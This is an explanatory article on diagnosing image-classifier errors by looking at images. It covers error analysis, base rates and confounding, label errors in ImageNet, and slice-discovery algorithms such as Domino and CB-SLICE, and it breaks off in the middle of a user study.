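# Diagnosing neural network errors by eye: where visual inspection misleads and how to check it

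## How errors are diagnosed by looking at images

Visual error diagnosis means looking at images to work out why an image classifier fails. These may be photographs that the classifier got wrong, or images that researchers compute from the network to see what it responds to. Engineers use the method to decide what to fix next, and researchers use it to learn what a network has picked up from its training data. It is quick, needs no statistics, and often reveals problems that an overall accuracy figure hides, but it also produces wrong diagnoses that look convincing.

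### Classifiers, test sets and errors

A classifier is a neural network that assigns each image one label from a fixed list. It uses the image's pixel values to compute a score for every label, then predicts the label with the highest score. For example, a hypothetical classifier for animal photographs labels most huskies correctly but labels some as "wolf", and many of those mislabeled photographs show snow. Anyone looking through them would soon suspect that the snow is causing the errors.

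Developers adjust a network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) on a training set of images with known labels, and hold back other images to test it. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a handbook for engineering teams, Ng (2018) splits the held-back images into two sets. The team uses the development set, or dev set, to make decisions, such as which of two versions to keep. It uses the test set only to measure the result, because a system tends to do better on the images a team used to tune it than on new ones. Accuracy is the fraction of images whose prediction matches the label. Published studies usually test networks on the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs and a list of 1,000 labels. Papers mostly report top-1 error, the share of images whose highest-scoring label is wrong. Some also report top-5 error, the share whose correct label is not among the five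 highest-scoring labels.

A misclassification is a mismatch between the predicted label and the dataset's label, and either can be wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled the whole ImageNet validation set from scratch and found that about 12 percent of the original labels were incorrect, a third of the images fit more than one label, and 3.8 percent contained nothing from the list of classes.

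Wrong labels are more common among the images a classifier misses than in the dataset as a whole. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the new annotations to check the images that one ResNet-50, a standard network, gets wrong. Excluding doubtful cases, 28 percent of these had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 percent of all images. Among the images that all 66 of the ImageNet-trained classifiers in the comparison got wrong, the share was 61 percent. The share of wrong labels among a classifier's mistakes is πc/f, where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the share of wrongly labeled images that the classifier misses, and f is the share of all images that it misses. The ResNet-50 misses about a quarter of all images, so c is roughly 0.63. Its prediction therefore differs from the label on about six in ten of the wrongly labeled images, but on only two in ten of the correctly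 labeled ones.

When a prediction disagrees with the label, people often find the network's answer reasonable, though a wrong label does not prove the prediction right, since both can be wrong. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, showed every mistake of a ResNet-101 to five crowd workers and asked whether the predicted class was relevant to the image. For 39.76 percent of the mistakes, all five said yes. The question was lenient, because a class can be relevant to an image without being the best label for it. Still, some of the "huskies" in the engineer's folder may be wolves that an annotator mislabeled, and a theory about snow would not explain those cases.

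### The manual routine

Ng illustrates the usual procedure with an app meant to find cat pictures. The team notices that the app mistakes some dogs for cats, and a colleague proposes spending a month on handling dogs better. Ng advises the team to first collect about 100 dev-set images that the system got wrong, look at each one, and count the dogs. If dogs make up 5 percent of the mistakes, fixing them all could raise an accuracy of 90 percent to at most 90.5 percent. If they make up half, accuracy could rise to 95 percent. Ng calls this limit the "ceiling", and an online lesson, *Carrying out error analysis*, teaches the same calculation.

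Teams usually suspect several causes of error at once, so they record the count in a spreadsheet with a row for each image, a column for each category and a space for comments. In the cat example, the columns are "dog", "great cat" (lions, panthers) and "blurry". An image can belong to more than one category, such as a blurry photo of a lion at the zoo on a rainy day. Viewers can also add categories as they go. For example, a viewer who notices after a dozen images that many have an Instagram filter adds a column for it and rechecks the earlier images. At a minute per image, the job takes less than two hours.

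Suppose 8 percent of the misclassified images are dogs, 43 percent are great cats and 61 percent are blurry. The team would then pick one of the larger groups to work on, after weighing how hard each is to fix. Ng also recommends adding a column for wrong labels once they seem common. Wrong labels that cause 0.6 percentage points of error account for only 6 percent of all errors at 90 percent accuracy, but 30 percent at 98 percent accuracy.

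Finding 8 dogs among 100 randomly chosen mistakes is consistent with a true share of about 4 to 15 percent. That range is wide, but narrow enough to rank dogs below great cats. Inspection can also lead a team to tune the system to the particular images it has seen. Ng recommends looking only at a random part of the dev set, the "Eyeball" set, and leaving the rest unseen. If performance improves much faster on the Eyeball set than on the rest, the team has overfitted to it.

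Researchers review errors on a similar scale. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten papers on language systems and found that their error analyses covered 50 to 200 mistakes, 85.5 on average, and often less than 5 percent of the total. The error categories were also loosely defined. When Wu and colleagues asked several experts to reproduce one error group from the same published description, the results ranged from 13.8 to 45.2 percent of all errors.

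Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large vision network made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs for which earlier experts had listed every acceptable label. Five reviewers voted on the predictions that no earlier panel had seen and discussed every image on which they disagreed. In one case they recognized a bridge in the background, worked out the city, searched for photographs of its taxis, and concluded that the network had been right to answer "taxi". They dropped 298 images because the prediction was correct, the case was unclear or the label was bad. They attributed 64 percent of the remaining 378 mistakes to confusion between similar classes, 14.3 percent to objects that resemble a class on the list but do not belong to it, 7.9 percent to unusual examples of a class, and 13.8 percent to what they called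 "spurious correlations".

### Three kinds of explanation image

A misclassified photograph and its predicted label show only the network's input and output. To see some of what happens in between, researchers use three kinds of computed or selected images.

A heatmap method takes one image and one prediction and produces a picture of the same size, marking the pixels it scores as important for that prediction. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) explain in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that most methods get these scores from the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. For a husky misclassified as a wolf, a heatmap might highlight the snow around its paws.

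Top-activating images are the images that produce the highest responses in a neuron, a single unit inside the network that responds to each image with a number. To find them, the researcher runs a whole dataset through the network and keeps the handful of images with the highest numbers, hoping that they have something visible in common. The method is still common, but *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) points out that units in early layers often respond to one small patch, in which case the full image tells the viewer little about what caused the response.

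Feature visualization also starts from a neuron, but instead of using photographs, an algorithm searches for the image x that maximizes the neuron's response f(x). *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes the usual procedure: start from some image and repeatedly replace x with x + η ∂f/∂x. Each step changes every pixel in the direction that raises the response, and η sets the step size. Without further constraints, the resulting synthetic image may be unrecognizable. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that optimization can produce "fooling" inputs that excite a unit without resembling any natural image.

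*Feature Visualization* (2017) treats this last technique as a separate line of research from attribution, the family that includes heatmaps. A heatmap is about one prediction, while the other two techniques are about one part of the network, so linking them to an error takes a further argument.

### What a diagnosis claims

One might make three different claims about the snow in the engineer's husky images, and in conversation people switch between them without noticing.

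"Many of the failures show snow" describes the folder of mistakes. It refers to P(snow | error), the share of mistakes that are snow photographs, which can be found by looking at the mistakes alone. "Snow photographs fail more often" is an association, meaning that P(error | snow) is greater than P(error | no snow). Checking it also requires looking at the huskies that the classifier got right. "It failed because of the snow" is a causal claim, meaning that the classifier would have classified the same picture correctly without the snow.

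An association can hold while the causal claim is false. Perhaps people who photograph huskies in snow tend to stand further away, and the classifier has trouble with small, distant dogs. Distance would then be a confounder, a third factor linked to both the snow and the error. Replacing the snow with grass in one of these pictures would still produce the answer "wolf", and collecting close-ups of huskies in snow would address the wrong problem. If the snow does cause the error, it is a shortcut, an attribute (a property of the image) that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

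*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard scheme of the computer scientist Judea Pearl to this kind of confusion. The paper is about language models, but the scheme also applies to images. It separates three kinds of claim, from weakest to strongest: that A goes with B (association), that changing A changes B (intervention), and that changing A would have changed B for this particular input (counterfactual). Evidence for a weaker kind of claim does not justify a stronger kind. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) likewise notes that, in causal reasoning generally, each step up takes stronger assumptions or more data. "Snow makes this classifier err" is a claim about interventions, while "the classifier got this husky wrong because of the snow" is a counterfactual claim. Counterfactual claims are easier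 to test on classifiers than in medicine, because one can run the same network on the original image and on an edited copy, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The hard part is making a copy that differs only in the snow.

Ng's ceiling still holds whatever the cause of the errors, because nobody can fix more dog mistakes than there are. But the handbook also describes error analysis as a way to understand the "underlying causes" of errors, and counting errors doesn't identify their causes. If 61 percent of the mistakes are on blurry images, sharpening those images might fix all of those mistakes or none.

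The "spurious correlation" category has the same weakness. Vasudevan and colleagues used it, among other cases, when the predicted object was not plausibly in the image but something else there might have misled the network. They checked the training data for support. For one image that the network had wrongly labeled "dishwasher", eight of the ten most similar training images showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. This makes the explanation a good deal more likely, but it remains a well-informed guess because they did not remove the dishes from the image and rerun the network.

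Wu and colleagues tested one suspicion at all three stages, for a program that answers questions by picking words out of a paragraph. Asked who created the 2005 theme for the television series *Doctor Who*, the program picked the man who had arranged the 1996 version. Four of the ten experts in their study suspected that such mistakes come from distractors, meaning other names, dates or numbers of the right type. This held up as a description, since 192 mistakes, 5.7 percent of the total, fitted the pattern. It did not hold up as an association, because the program was exactly right 79 percent of the time when distractors were present and 80 percent of the time on all questions with that type of answer. Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrongly chosen words with a meaningless symbol in all 192 cases. The answer became correct in 48 percent of them, changed to another wrong one in 29 percent,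 and stayed in the same place in 23 percent. The 48 percent may overstate the effect of distractors, since deleting the program's first choice pushes it towards its second.

### Where a viewer can go wrong

The engineer who blames the snow may have chosen the wrong images to examine. Looking only at misclassified huskies, the engineer can't tell how many of the correctly classified ones also stood in snow, and that number is needed to judge whether snow is to blame.

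Visual inspection can also mislead because a network can use patterns in the pixels that people do not see. In that case, the snow may only be the most visible thing the failures have in common. Expectations can mislead too. Someone who has heard about classifiers that rely on backgrounds will look at the background first, find snow, and stop looking. Leavitt and Morcos warn that visual inspection invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not, and can work like a Rorschach test, in which people read their own ideas into an inkblot. How far this criticism applies to qualitative research in general is disputed.

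A heatmap that highlights the snow helps only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects what the network computes. It seems to settle the question because it comes from the network rather than the engineer, but Leavitt and Morcos observe that a striking picture can give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful. If the same method would highlight the same snow for a network with random weights, the engineer has learned about the photograph rather than the classifier.

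## Why misclassified images need a comparison group

Suppose the engineer's test set contains 2,000 photographs of huskies, and the classifier gets 104 of them wrong. (All the husky numbers here are invented.) Snow appears in 61 of the 104 misclassified photographs, or 59 percent. It looks like a plausible cause of the errors, but to judge whether it is, the engineer also needs to know how many of the 1,896 correctly classified photographs show snow.

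### Base rates

The base rate of an attribute is the share of all images that have it, including those classified correctly. The table compares two test sets with the same 104 mistakes but different base rates of snow.

| | Snow is common: snow | Snow is common: no snow | Snow is rarer: snow | Snow is rarer: no snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 61 | 43 | 61 | 43 |
| Correct | 1,112 | 784 | 439 | 1,457 |
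| All | 1,173 | 827 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Error rate | 5.2% | 5.2% | 12.2% | 2.9% |

If 1,173 of the photographs show snow, the classifier fails equally often with and without it, and snow appears in most of the mistakes only because it appears in most husky photographs. If only 500 show snow, the classifier fails about four times as often on those photographs as on the rest. The 104 misclassified photographs are the same in both cases, so an engineer who looks only at them can't tell which case is true.

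The usual summary of such a table is the risk ratio:

RR = P(error | snow) / P(error | no snow)

It is 1.0 in the first test set and 4.3 in the second. Bayes' rule gives a closely related ratio that is often easier to get:

P(error | snow) / P(error) = P(snow | error) / P(snow)

The right-hand side is the share of snow among the mistakes divided by the base rate of snow. This ratio is 58.7/58.7 = 1 in the first test set and 58.7/25 = 2.3 in the second. Someone who has already counted the mistakes that contain snow needs only the base rate, which they can estimate from a random sample of all the images.

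*ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) provides base rates of this kind for the whole ImageNet validation set. Annotators compared each photograph with three typical pictures of its class and ticked which of 16 factors set it apart. They ticked pose, which included the object's position in the frame, for 39,862 of the 50,000 images, and background for 35,467. Someone looking through a classifier's mistakes will therefore find unusual poses and backgrounds in most of them, whether or not these make errors more likely.

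To compare the factors, Idrissi and colleagues kept only the main one for each image, which a language program picked by matching the annotator's written comments to the ticked factors. They then computed the second ratio above. For a vision transformer with 84 percent accuracy, three factors were a little over twice as common among the mistakes as overall: unusual texture (a shorn sheep, for example), objects partly hidden behind something, and unusual subtypes of a class. But texture was the main factor in only 283 images. At twice the average error rate, those images account for roughly 90 of the network's 8,000 or so mistakes. Someone inspecting a sample of 100 mistakes would therefore see about one of them, but would often see pose, which was one of the network's strengths.

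Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people can tell where a network does badly by looking at its mistakes. They recruited 15 computer science students and trained a network to detect objects in everyday scenes. In one part of the study, the students saw 20 randomly chosen photographs in which the network had missed an object such as a giraffe, and described a group of images on which they thought it did badly. The researchers then found images that fitted each description and measured how often the network detected the object in them. They counted a description as correct if this rate was at least 20 percentage points below the network's overall rate for that object.

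Only 35 percent of the descriptions passed. The students did better when search algorithms had grouped the images. Even in the random condition, they had first seen 40 random photographs of the same object with the errors marked, so they were not looking only at mistakes. A gap of 20 points is also a demanding standard, and Johnson and colleagues did not measure how often a random guess would meet it. Still, a team that acted on these descriptions would usually have targeted images that were not much harder than the rest.

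### Confounding by distance

In the second test set, snow photographs really do fail more often. Now suppose the engineer also records how far away the dog is.

| | Photographs | Misclassified | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, distant | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Snow, near | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| No snow, distant | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| No snow, near | 1,300 | 13 | 1% |

The totals are still 61 mistakes among 500 snow photographs and 43 among 1,500 others, but at either distance, snow makes no difference to the error rate. Distance is the confounder, because the network makes more mistakes on distant shots, which make up 80 percent of the snow photographs and 13 percent of the others.

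The remedy is to compare like with like. The engineer divides the images into groups, or strata, that share a value z of the suspected confounder, and computes a risk ratio in each:

RR(z) = P(error | snow, z) / P(error | no snow, z)

Here it is 15/15 = 1 for distant shots and 1/1 = 1 for near ones. To get a single figure, the engineer can ask what the error rate would be if snow photographs had the same mix of distances as the whole test set:

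adjusted error rate with snow = Σ P(error | snow, z) × P(z)

Distant shots make up 30 percent of all the photographs, so the result is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 1% = 5.2%. The same calculation for photographs without snow also gives 5.2%, so the fourfold difference disappears.

A confounder can also hide a real effect. Suppose instead that snow doubles the error rate at both distances, from 15 to 30 percent for distant shots and from 1 to 2 percent for near ones, but that people mostly photograph huskies in snow from close up. With 100 distant and 900 near shots in snow, the classifier makes 30 + 18 = 48 mistakes in 1,000. With 300 distant and 700 near shots elsewhere, it makes 45 + 7 = 52 in 1,000. The snow photographs have a slightly lower error rate overall, so an engineer who compared only the totals would wrongly rule out snow as a cause of errors.

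Stratifying only controls for confounders that someone has thought of and recorded. It also leaves fewer images in each group. The 1 percent error rate for near shots in snow comes from a single mistake in 100 photographs, which is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 5 percent. Some attributes should not serve as strata because the suspected cause may act through them. A white dog on snow has little contrast with its background, so if low contrast is what confuses the classifier, comparing only images with equal contrast would hide the effect of snow. A comparison within strata therefore makes a causal claim more plausible but does not prove it. Editing the snow out of the picture is a more direct test.

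Labeling errors may also confound *ImageNet-X*. When Idrissi and colleagues checked ImageNet's original labels against a later relabeling, the accuracy of the labels varied across the 16 factors in much the same way as the accuracy of the best classifiers. The study left open whether classifiers do badly on shorn sheep because of the texture, or appear to do badly because annotators mislabeled more of those images.

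### How many images to look at

Recording snow in all 2,000 photographs is tedious, and on a test set of 50,000 few teams would do it. There is a cheaper design, which epidemiologists call a case-control study: take the 104 mistakes and an equal number of correctly classified photographs, chosen at random. In the second test set, 23 percent of the correct photographs show snow, so the engineer would expect about 24 with snow and 80 without. The comparison then uses the odds ratio:

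OR = (61 × 80) / (43 × 24) = 4.7

This odds ratio is close to the risk ratio of 4.3, as it always is when errors are rare. The engineer can't compute a risk ratio directly from a sample of half mistakes and half correct classifications, because she chose that proportion herself.

A sample this small leaves a good deal of uncertainty. The usual 95 percent range for an odds ratio is

exp( ln OR ± 1.96 × √(1/61 + 1/43 + 1/24 + 1/80) )

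which here runs from 2.6 to 8.6. The engineer can be fairly sure that snow photographs fail more often, but not whether they fail three times or eight times as often.

Smaller differences are hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a team with thousands of mistakes inspects a random 100 and finds snow in 59. The standard error of that share is √(0.59 × 0.41 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 49 and 69 percent. If 50 of 100 correct photographs also show snow, the gap is 9 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so chance could explain it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, the team would need roughly 390 images from each group. A hundred mistakes are enough to rank large categories of error, as in the manual routine described earlier, but rarely enough to find a cause with a moderate effect.

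The calculations so far assume that the engineer had snow in mind before opening the folder. In practice, a person looking through photographs of huskies also notices fences, collars, children, shadows and puppies. Suppose the engineer tests 40 such attributes, none of which has any effect, and accepts any result that would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

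1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87

and the expected number of false alarms is two. Real attributes overlap (snow tends to come with winter coats), which usually lowers the probability somewhat, but not enough to make the problem go away.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The fourfold difference in the second test set would easily meet this threshold. Finding snow in 59 of 100 misclassified photographs and 45 of 100 correctly classified ones would just meet the ordinary threshold of 0.05 but not the corrected one.

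This correction is hard to apply to visual inspection because nobody knows what number to divide by. A viewer considers and drops dozens of attributes at a glance and remembers only the one that stood out. It is safer to use the first set of images only to generate ideas, then write down the best idea and test it on images nobody has looked at. A single test on fresh images needs no correction, however many ideas the viewer had beforehand. These images can come from the part of the dev set that Ng advises teams to leave unseen.

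### Definitions that work on both sides

A comparison also fails if the viewer records snow more readily in the mistakes than in the correct photographs. This can easily happen because people look more closely at a picture when they are searching for the cause of a mistake. In the first test set, for example, snow has no association with errors. But if the engineer spots the snow in all 61 of the mistakes that have it and in only 80 percent of the correct photographs that have it, the measured error rates are 6.4 percent with snow and 4.1 percent without. Uneven attention alone produces this risk ratio of 1.6.

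A written definition helps, but people interpret it differently. Wu and colleagues asked ten experts, who had all built question-answering programs, to reproduce the categories in a published analysis of 50 mistakes by one program. The experts wrote rules to pick out those categories from all of the program's mistakes. Their results varied most for "imprecise answer boundaries", meaning answers that begin or end in slightly the wrong place. One expert included any answer that was off by at most two words on either side, which covered 22.1 percent of the mistakes. Another required a high overlap in words with the correct answer, which covered 13.8 percent.

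The experts did not find this category difficult, and they rated the fidelity of their own versions at 4.8 out of 5 on average, much higher than for a category they found vague. So a person's confidence in a definition is poor evidence that someone else would apply it the same way. "Snow" has the same problem, since it might or might not include a white mountain on the horizon or a few flakes on the dog's fur.

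Once a rule is exact enough for a computer to apply, running it on the correct cases too takes almost no extra work. Wu and colleagues tested the suspicion about distractors (wrong names, dates or numbers of the right type) this way and found that the mistakes had been misleading. The program gave exactly the right answer to 68 percent of all questions. When distractors were present and the program had at least picked an answer of the right type, it was exactly right 88 percent of the time. All 192 mistakes that looked like distraction came from this group, where the program did unusually well. The 88 percent is somewhat inflated, because requiring an answer of the right type excludes only wrong answers. Even so, the experts who had held the suspicion rejected or revised it after building groups like these.

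### Mistakes that people can settle by looking

Some questions about a misclassified image need no comparison group. A person who knows dogs can often tell whether a photograph shows a husky by looking at it, so visual inspection is good at finding wrong and ambiguous labels. Finding out whether snow makes the classifier fail, however, requires looking at many photographs.

In a careful review, Vasudevan and colleagues examined 676 apparent mistakes, 221 of which involved predictions that no earlier panel had judged. When the five reviewers disagreed about one of these, those in the minority could argue their case before a final vote, and a tie counted as unclear. This discussion mattered because quite often one reviewer had noticed something the other four had missed. In 140 of the 221 cases, the panel decided that the prediction was right or the label was wrong.

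The reviewers then rechecked the remaining images, including those that the earlier panel had judged. They struck out 44 percent of the apparent mistakes, which raised the network's accuracy from 96.3 to 97.9 percent. They graded about 40 percent of the remaining mistakes as "major", meaning that a person who understood the class definitions would find the prediction obviously wrong. For a second network, 92 of 198 new predictions were likewise correct or made on problematic images, and the same was true of 47 out of 100 for a different set of photographs. These networks were among the best of 2022, and the share of apparent mistakes that are due to annotation errors grows as classifiers improve. Guo found that wrong labels made up 18 percent of the mistakes of AlexNet, a network from 2012, but 42 percent of those of the most accurate of 66 classifiers.

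However, looking at an image does not always reveal what is wrong with its label. While relabeling, Volkov and colleagues found a snake labeled as a Saharan horned viper. They had to trace the photograph to a biologist in Utah to identify it as a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same to a layperson. Other problems lie outside the image. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) lists overlapping class definitions, differences between the training and validation images, and duplicates, as well as labeling errors.

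The duplicates show that an error can have a cause no viewer could see. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 validation images had pixel-for-pixel copies in the training set, all with different labels. A ResNet-50 matched the validation label on only 26.9 percent of these images. When the researchers removed the copies from the training set and retrained the network, the figure rose to 40.2 percent. Part of the problem was that the network had learned the same pictures with different labels, but an engineer studying the photographs might have blamed the backgrounds or poses instead.

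### Wrong labels that the classifier agrees with

Reviewing only the mistakes also misses some label errors. If a label is wrong and the classifier predicts the same label, the image counts as correct and is not reviewed. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have found such cases. The new annotations cover every image, so one can now count them. The table uses Guo's figures for a ResNet-50. It leaves out doubtful images and rounds counts derived from percentages to the nearest ten.

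| | Label wrong | Label right | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction differs from label | 3,180 | 8,340 | 11,518 |
| Prediction matches label | 2,230 | 35,160 | 37,394 |
| All | 5,410 | 43,500 | 48,912 |

A reviewer who checked all 11,518 mistakes would still miss 41 percent of the wrong labels. The 2,230 images in the second row are also real failures of the classifier, because it named something that the annotators did not find in the picture.

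So many matches on a list of 1,000 classes are unlikely to be chance. More plausibly, the training data contains the same labeling errors and the network has learned them. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites an earlier finding that high-capacity models tend to reproduce systematic label errors. It also cites a study, done with ecologists on 269 mostly animal classes, which found that 12 percent of the labels were wrong overall but more than 90 percent were wrong in some classes. A classifier trained on such labels could look nearly perfect on the classes it has learned wrongly.

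Because of this blind spot, a review of mistakes can only raise a classifier's measured accuracy, by turning errors into successes. When Stock and Cisse counted a prediction as correct if at least four of five crowd workers found it relevant, the error rate of their ResNet-101 fell from 22.69 to 9.47 percent, and they concluded that ImageNet was almost solved. When Volkov and colleagues relabeled every image and accepted any class that was present, the accuracy of the networks trained on ImageNet's labels rose by at most 1.2 percentage points. The accuracy of the best of them, EVA-02, went from 91.33 to 91.38 percent, so its gains from corrected labels and its losses almost cancelled out. The two studies tested different networks, and the crowd workers' question was lenient, so the one-sided review explains only part of the difference between their results.

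The relabelings are also open to dispute. Guo compared the new annotations with ReaL, a 2020 relabeling in which raters accepted or rejected classes that several models had proposed. The two agree on whether the original label is right for 86 percent of images. But only 3,008 of the nearly 9,900 labels marked wrong in at least one relabeling are marked wrong in both. Individual viewers also overlook errors. In a small check with known answers, one volunteer never called a correct label wrong but accepted 4 of 14 wrong ones.

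A team that reviews its classifier's mistakes can compare them with a random sample of images on which the prediction and the label agree. With the ResNet-50 in the table, about 6 in every 100 of the sampled images would have a wrong label.

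## Finding groups of images with high error rates

Someone has to suspect that snow matters before comparing error rates with and without it, and nobody can check every possible attribute by hand. In slice discovery, an algorithm first searches for groups of similar images on which the classifier often fails. A person or another model then identifies what the images in each group have in common.

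### What counts as a slice

A slice is a group of images that share an attribute and have a markedly higher error rate than the rest. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, write this condition as

e(y, a) ≫ e(y, not a)

where e is the error rate, y is a class such as "husky" and a is an attribute such as snow. Both groups come from the same class, so a class that is difficult throughout does not count as a slice.

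The sign ≫ means "much greater than", and researchers must choose a threshold for each study. The snow photographs in the earlier example would not qualify under the 20-point rule of Johnson and colleagues, because their error rate is only 7 points above the overall rate. Such a rule suits a network that makes many mistakes, but it would miss most weak spots in an accurate one.

### How the algorithms work

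Many later methods follow the approach of Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022. Domino first uses CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, to turn each image into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar images have vectors close together. CLIP can also turn phrases into vectors, so the vector for a photograph of a dog in snow is close to the one for the phrase "a dog in the snow".

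Domino then sorts the images into groups. Sorting by appearance alone might produce groups such as puppies or close-ups, whether or not the classifier has trouble with them, so Domino also uses the labels and predictions. In the version that Liu and colleagues give, it looks for the groups S that maximize

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(uᵢ | Sⱼ) × [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ

The first sum runs over the images and the second over the groups. P(Sⱼ) is the share of images in group j. The other factors measure how well image i's vector u, label y and prediction ŷ fit that group. The exponent γ sets how much the label and prediction matter. At γ = 0, the algorithm groups images by appearance alone. At higher values, it favors groups whose members share a label and a prediction, such as huskies misclassified as wolves.

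To name a group, Domino compares its average vector with the vectors of many candidate phrases and picks the closest. Liu and colleagues, who worked with chest X-rays, took words from the radiologists' reports. They scored each word by how much more prominent it was in a group's reports than in reports for correctly classified images of the same class. Because of this comparison, a word that appears in nearly every report scores close to zero. The last step is to test the named group on images that the algorithm has not used.

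Liu and colleagues checked this approach by planting faults in their classifiers. They trained one network on data in which tubes and other medical devices appeared mostly in patients without a collapsed lung, and another on data with very few side views of enlarged hearts. For a third, they flipped 30 percent of the labels on frontal views that showed a medical finding. They then took the ten images most typical of a discovered slice and counted how many belonged to the planted group.

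With vectors of the images alone, the share was 57 percent for the devices, 62 percent for the side views and 67 percent for the flipped labels. Among all mistakes, without grouping, it was 47, 30 and 67 percent. Grouping therefore helped a lot with the side views, a little with the devices and not at all with the flipped labels. Even these figures overstate how useful the grouping would be in practice, because each run could return up to five slices and the researchers scored the one that fitted best. An engineer who doesn't know the answer cannot pick out that slice.

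### Newer methods

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, start with the names instead of the groups. They designed their method for object detectors, which find objects in a picture and draw boxes around them, but also tried it on classifiers. A language model lists conditions that might cause trouble, such as "bicycle at night", and adds others based on descriptions of a sample of the images. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words, then gets a yes-or-no question about whether each object fits each condition. From the model's internal scores for the two words, z_yes and z_no, the method computes a matching score between 0 and 1:

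c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the detector does badly on bicycles at night, its error rate should rise with c. To test this, the method ranks the objects with c above 0.5, slides a window along the ranking, and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. It keeps a condition if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. The condition "dumpsters that look like trucks" passed the test, but "very distant cars" failed because the errors showed no consistent trend.

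Taking the steepest of many lines raises the risk of false alarms. In a window of five images whose scores run evenly from 0.90 to 0.94, a single mistake on the highest-scoring image produces a slope of 20, so the threshold only guards against chance results if the windows are large. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation between score and error. This version did about as well, so it is the safer choice.

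For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues had three experienced researchers define error patterns and annotators mark every example of them. On average, 73 percent of the ten objects the new method ranked highest for a pattern belonged to it, compared with 63 percent for HiBug2, the best earlier method. The new method's list of 102 conditions covered 90 percent of the patterns, while HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations covered 71 percent. But Zhang and colleagues had replaced every prediction outside these patterns with the correct answer, so the methods never had to separate the patterns from unrelated mistakes, as they would on a real network.

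*CB-SLICE*, by contrast, gets its names from the network itself. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then computes the label from those predictions alone. To find out which concepts matter for the mistakes, they set each one to "absent" and then to "present" and measure how far the output moves:

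T = (1 − c) × D(ŷ₀, ŷ) + c × D(ŷ₁, ŷ)

Here c is the probability that the network assigns to the concept, and ŷ is its original label probabilities. The label probabilities after the change are ŷ₀ and ŷ₁, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The method groups the mistakes by their predictions for the concepts with the highest T. It then names each group after the concepts that most strongly determine which images belong to it.

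In Waterbirds, a dataset where most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, the method found a group of landbirds on water that the network had called waterbirds. The network had also wrongly predicted "medium size" for these birds, which set them apart from other landbirds on water. About 94 percent of the birds annotated as medium-sized are waterbirds, and none of the medium-sized birds on lakes are landbirds. Someone looking at the images would blame the water, but the network classified about 80 percent of landbirds on water correctly.

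On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE matched the groups known to have high error rates more closely than Domino did. Of the images most typical of its best-matching slices, 78 percent belonged to those groups for one version of the network and 83 percent for another, compared with 72 and 62 percent for Domino. Such scores are hard to compare between studies. Zhang and colleagues report 100 percent for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues report 53 percent on an ordinary network. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where landbirds on water are rare, which may explain part of the gap.

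CB-SLICE also needs a concept bottleneck model and a good list of concepts, so a team with an ordinary classifier would have to train a second network, which might make different mistakes. CB-SLICE groups only the misclassified images, so the team still has to look at correctly classified ones to find out whether a group has a high error rate.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) group images without using the classifier's errors. They subtract the average vector of each class from the vectors of its images, which removes much of the information that identifies a dog's breed and leaves more of the information about its surroundings. An algorithm groups the resulting vectors, and GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model, receives a collage of ten images from each group and returns five words. The researchers then compute the classifier's accuracy in each group.

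On 887 test photographs of dogs, this produced nine groups, including puppies, dogs in snow and dogs on furniture. Accuracy within the groups ranged from 71 to 96 percent, compared with 90 percent overall. However, the algorithm left 469 photographs ungrouped, and these contained about half of the mistakes.

### Naming a group by looking at it

Most of these methods end with a person or a model looking at a set of similar images and deciding what they share. Naming the set therefore still relies on visual inspection, although the images are better sorted.

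Johnson and colleagues tested how well people do this by showing 15 students sets of pictures chosen in three ways: by Domino, by a second algorithm called PlaneSpot, and by picking mistakes at random. Each method produced four sets for each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), for a total of 60. Each student saw 12 sets, without knowing which method had produced them, and wrote one description per set.

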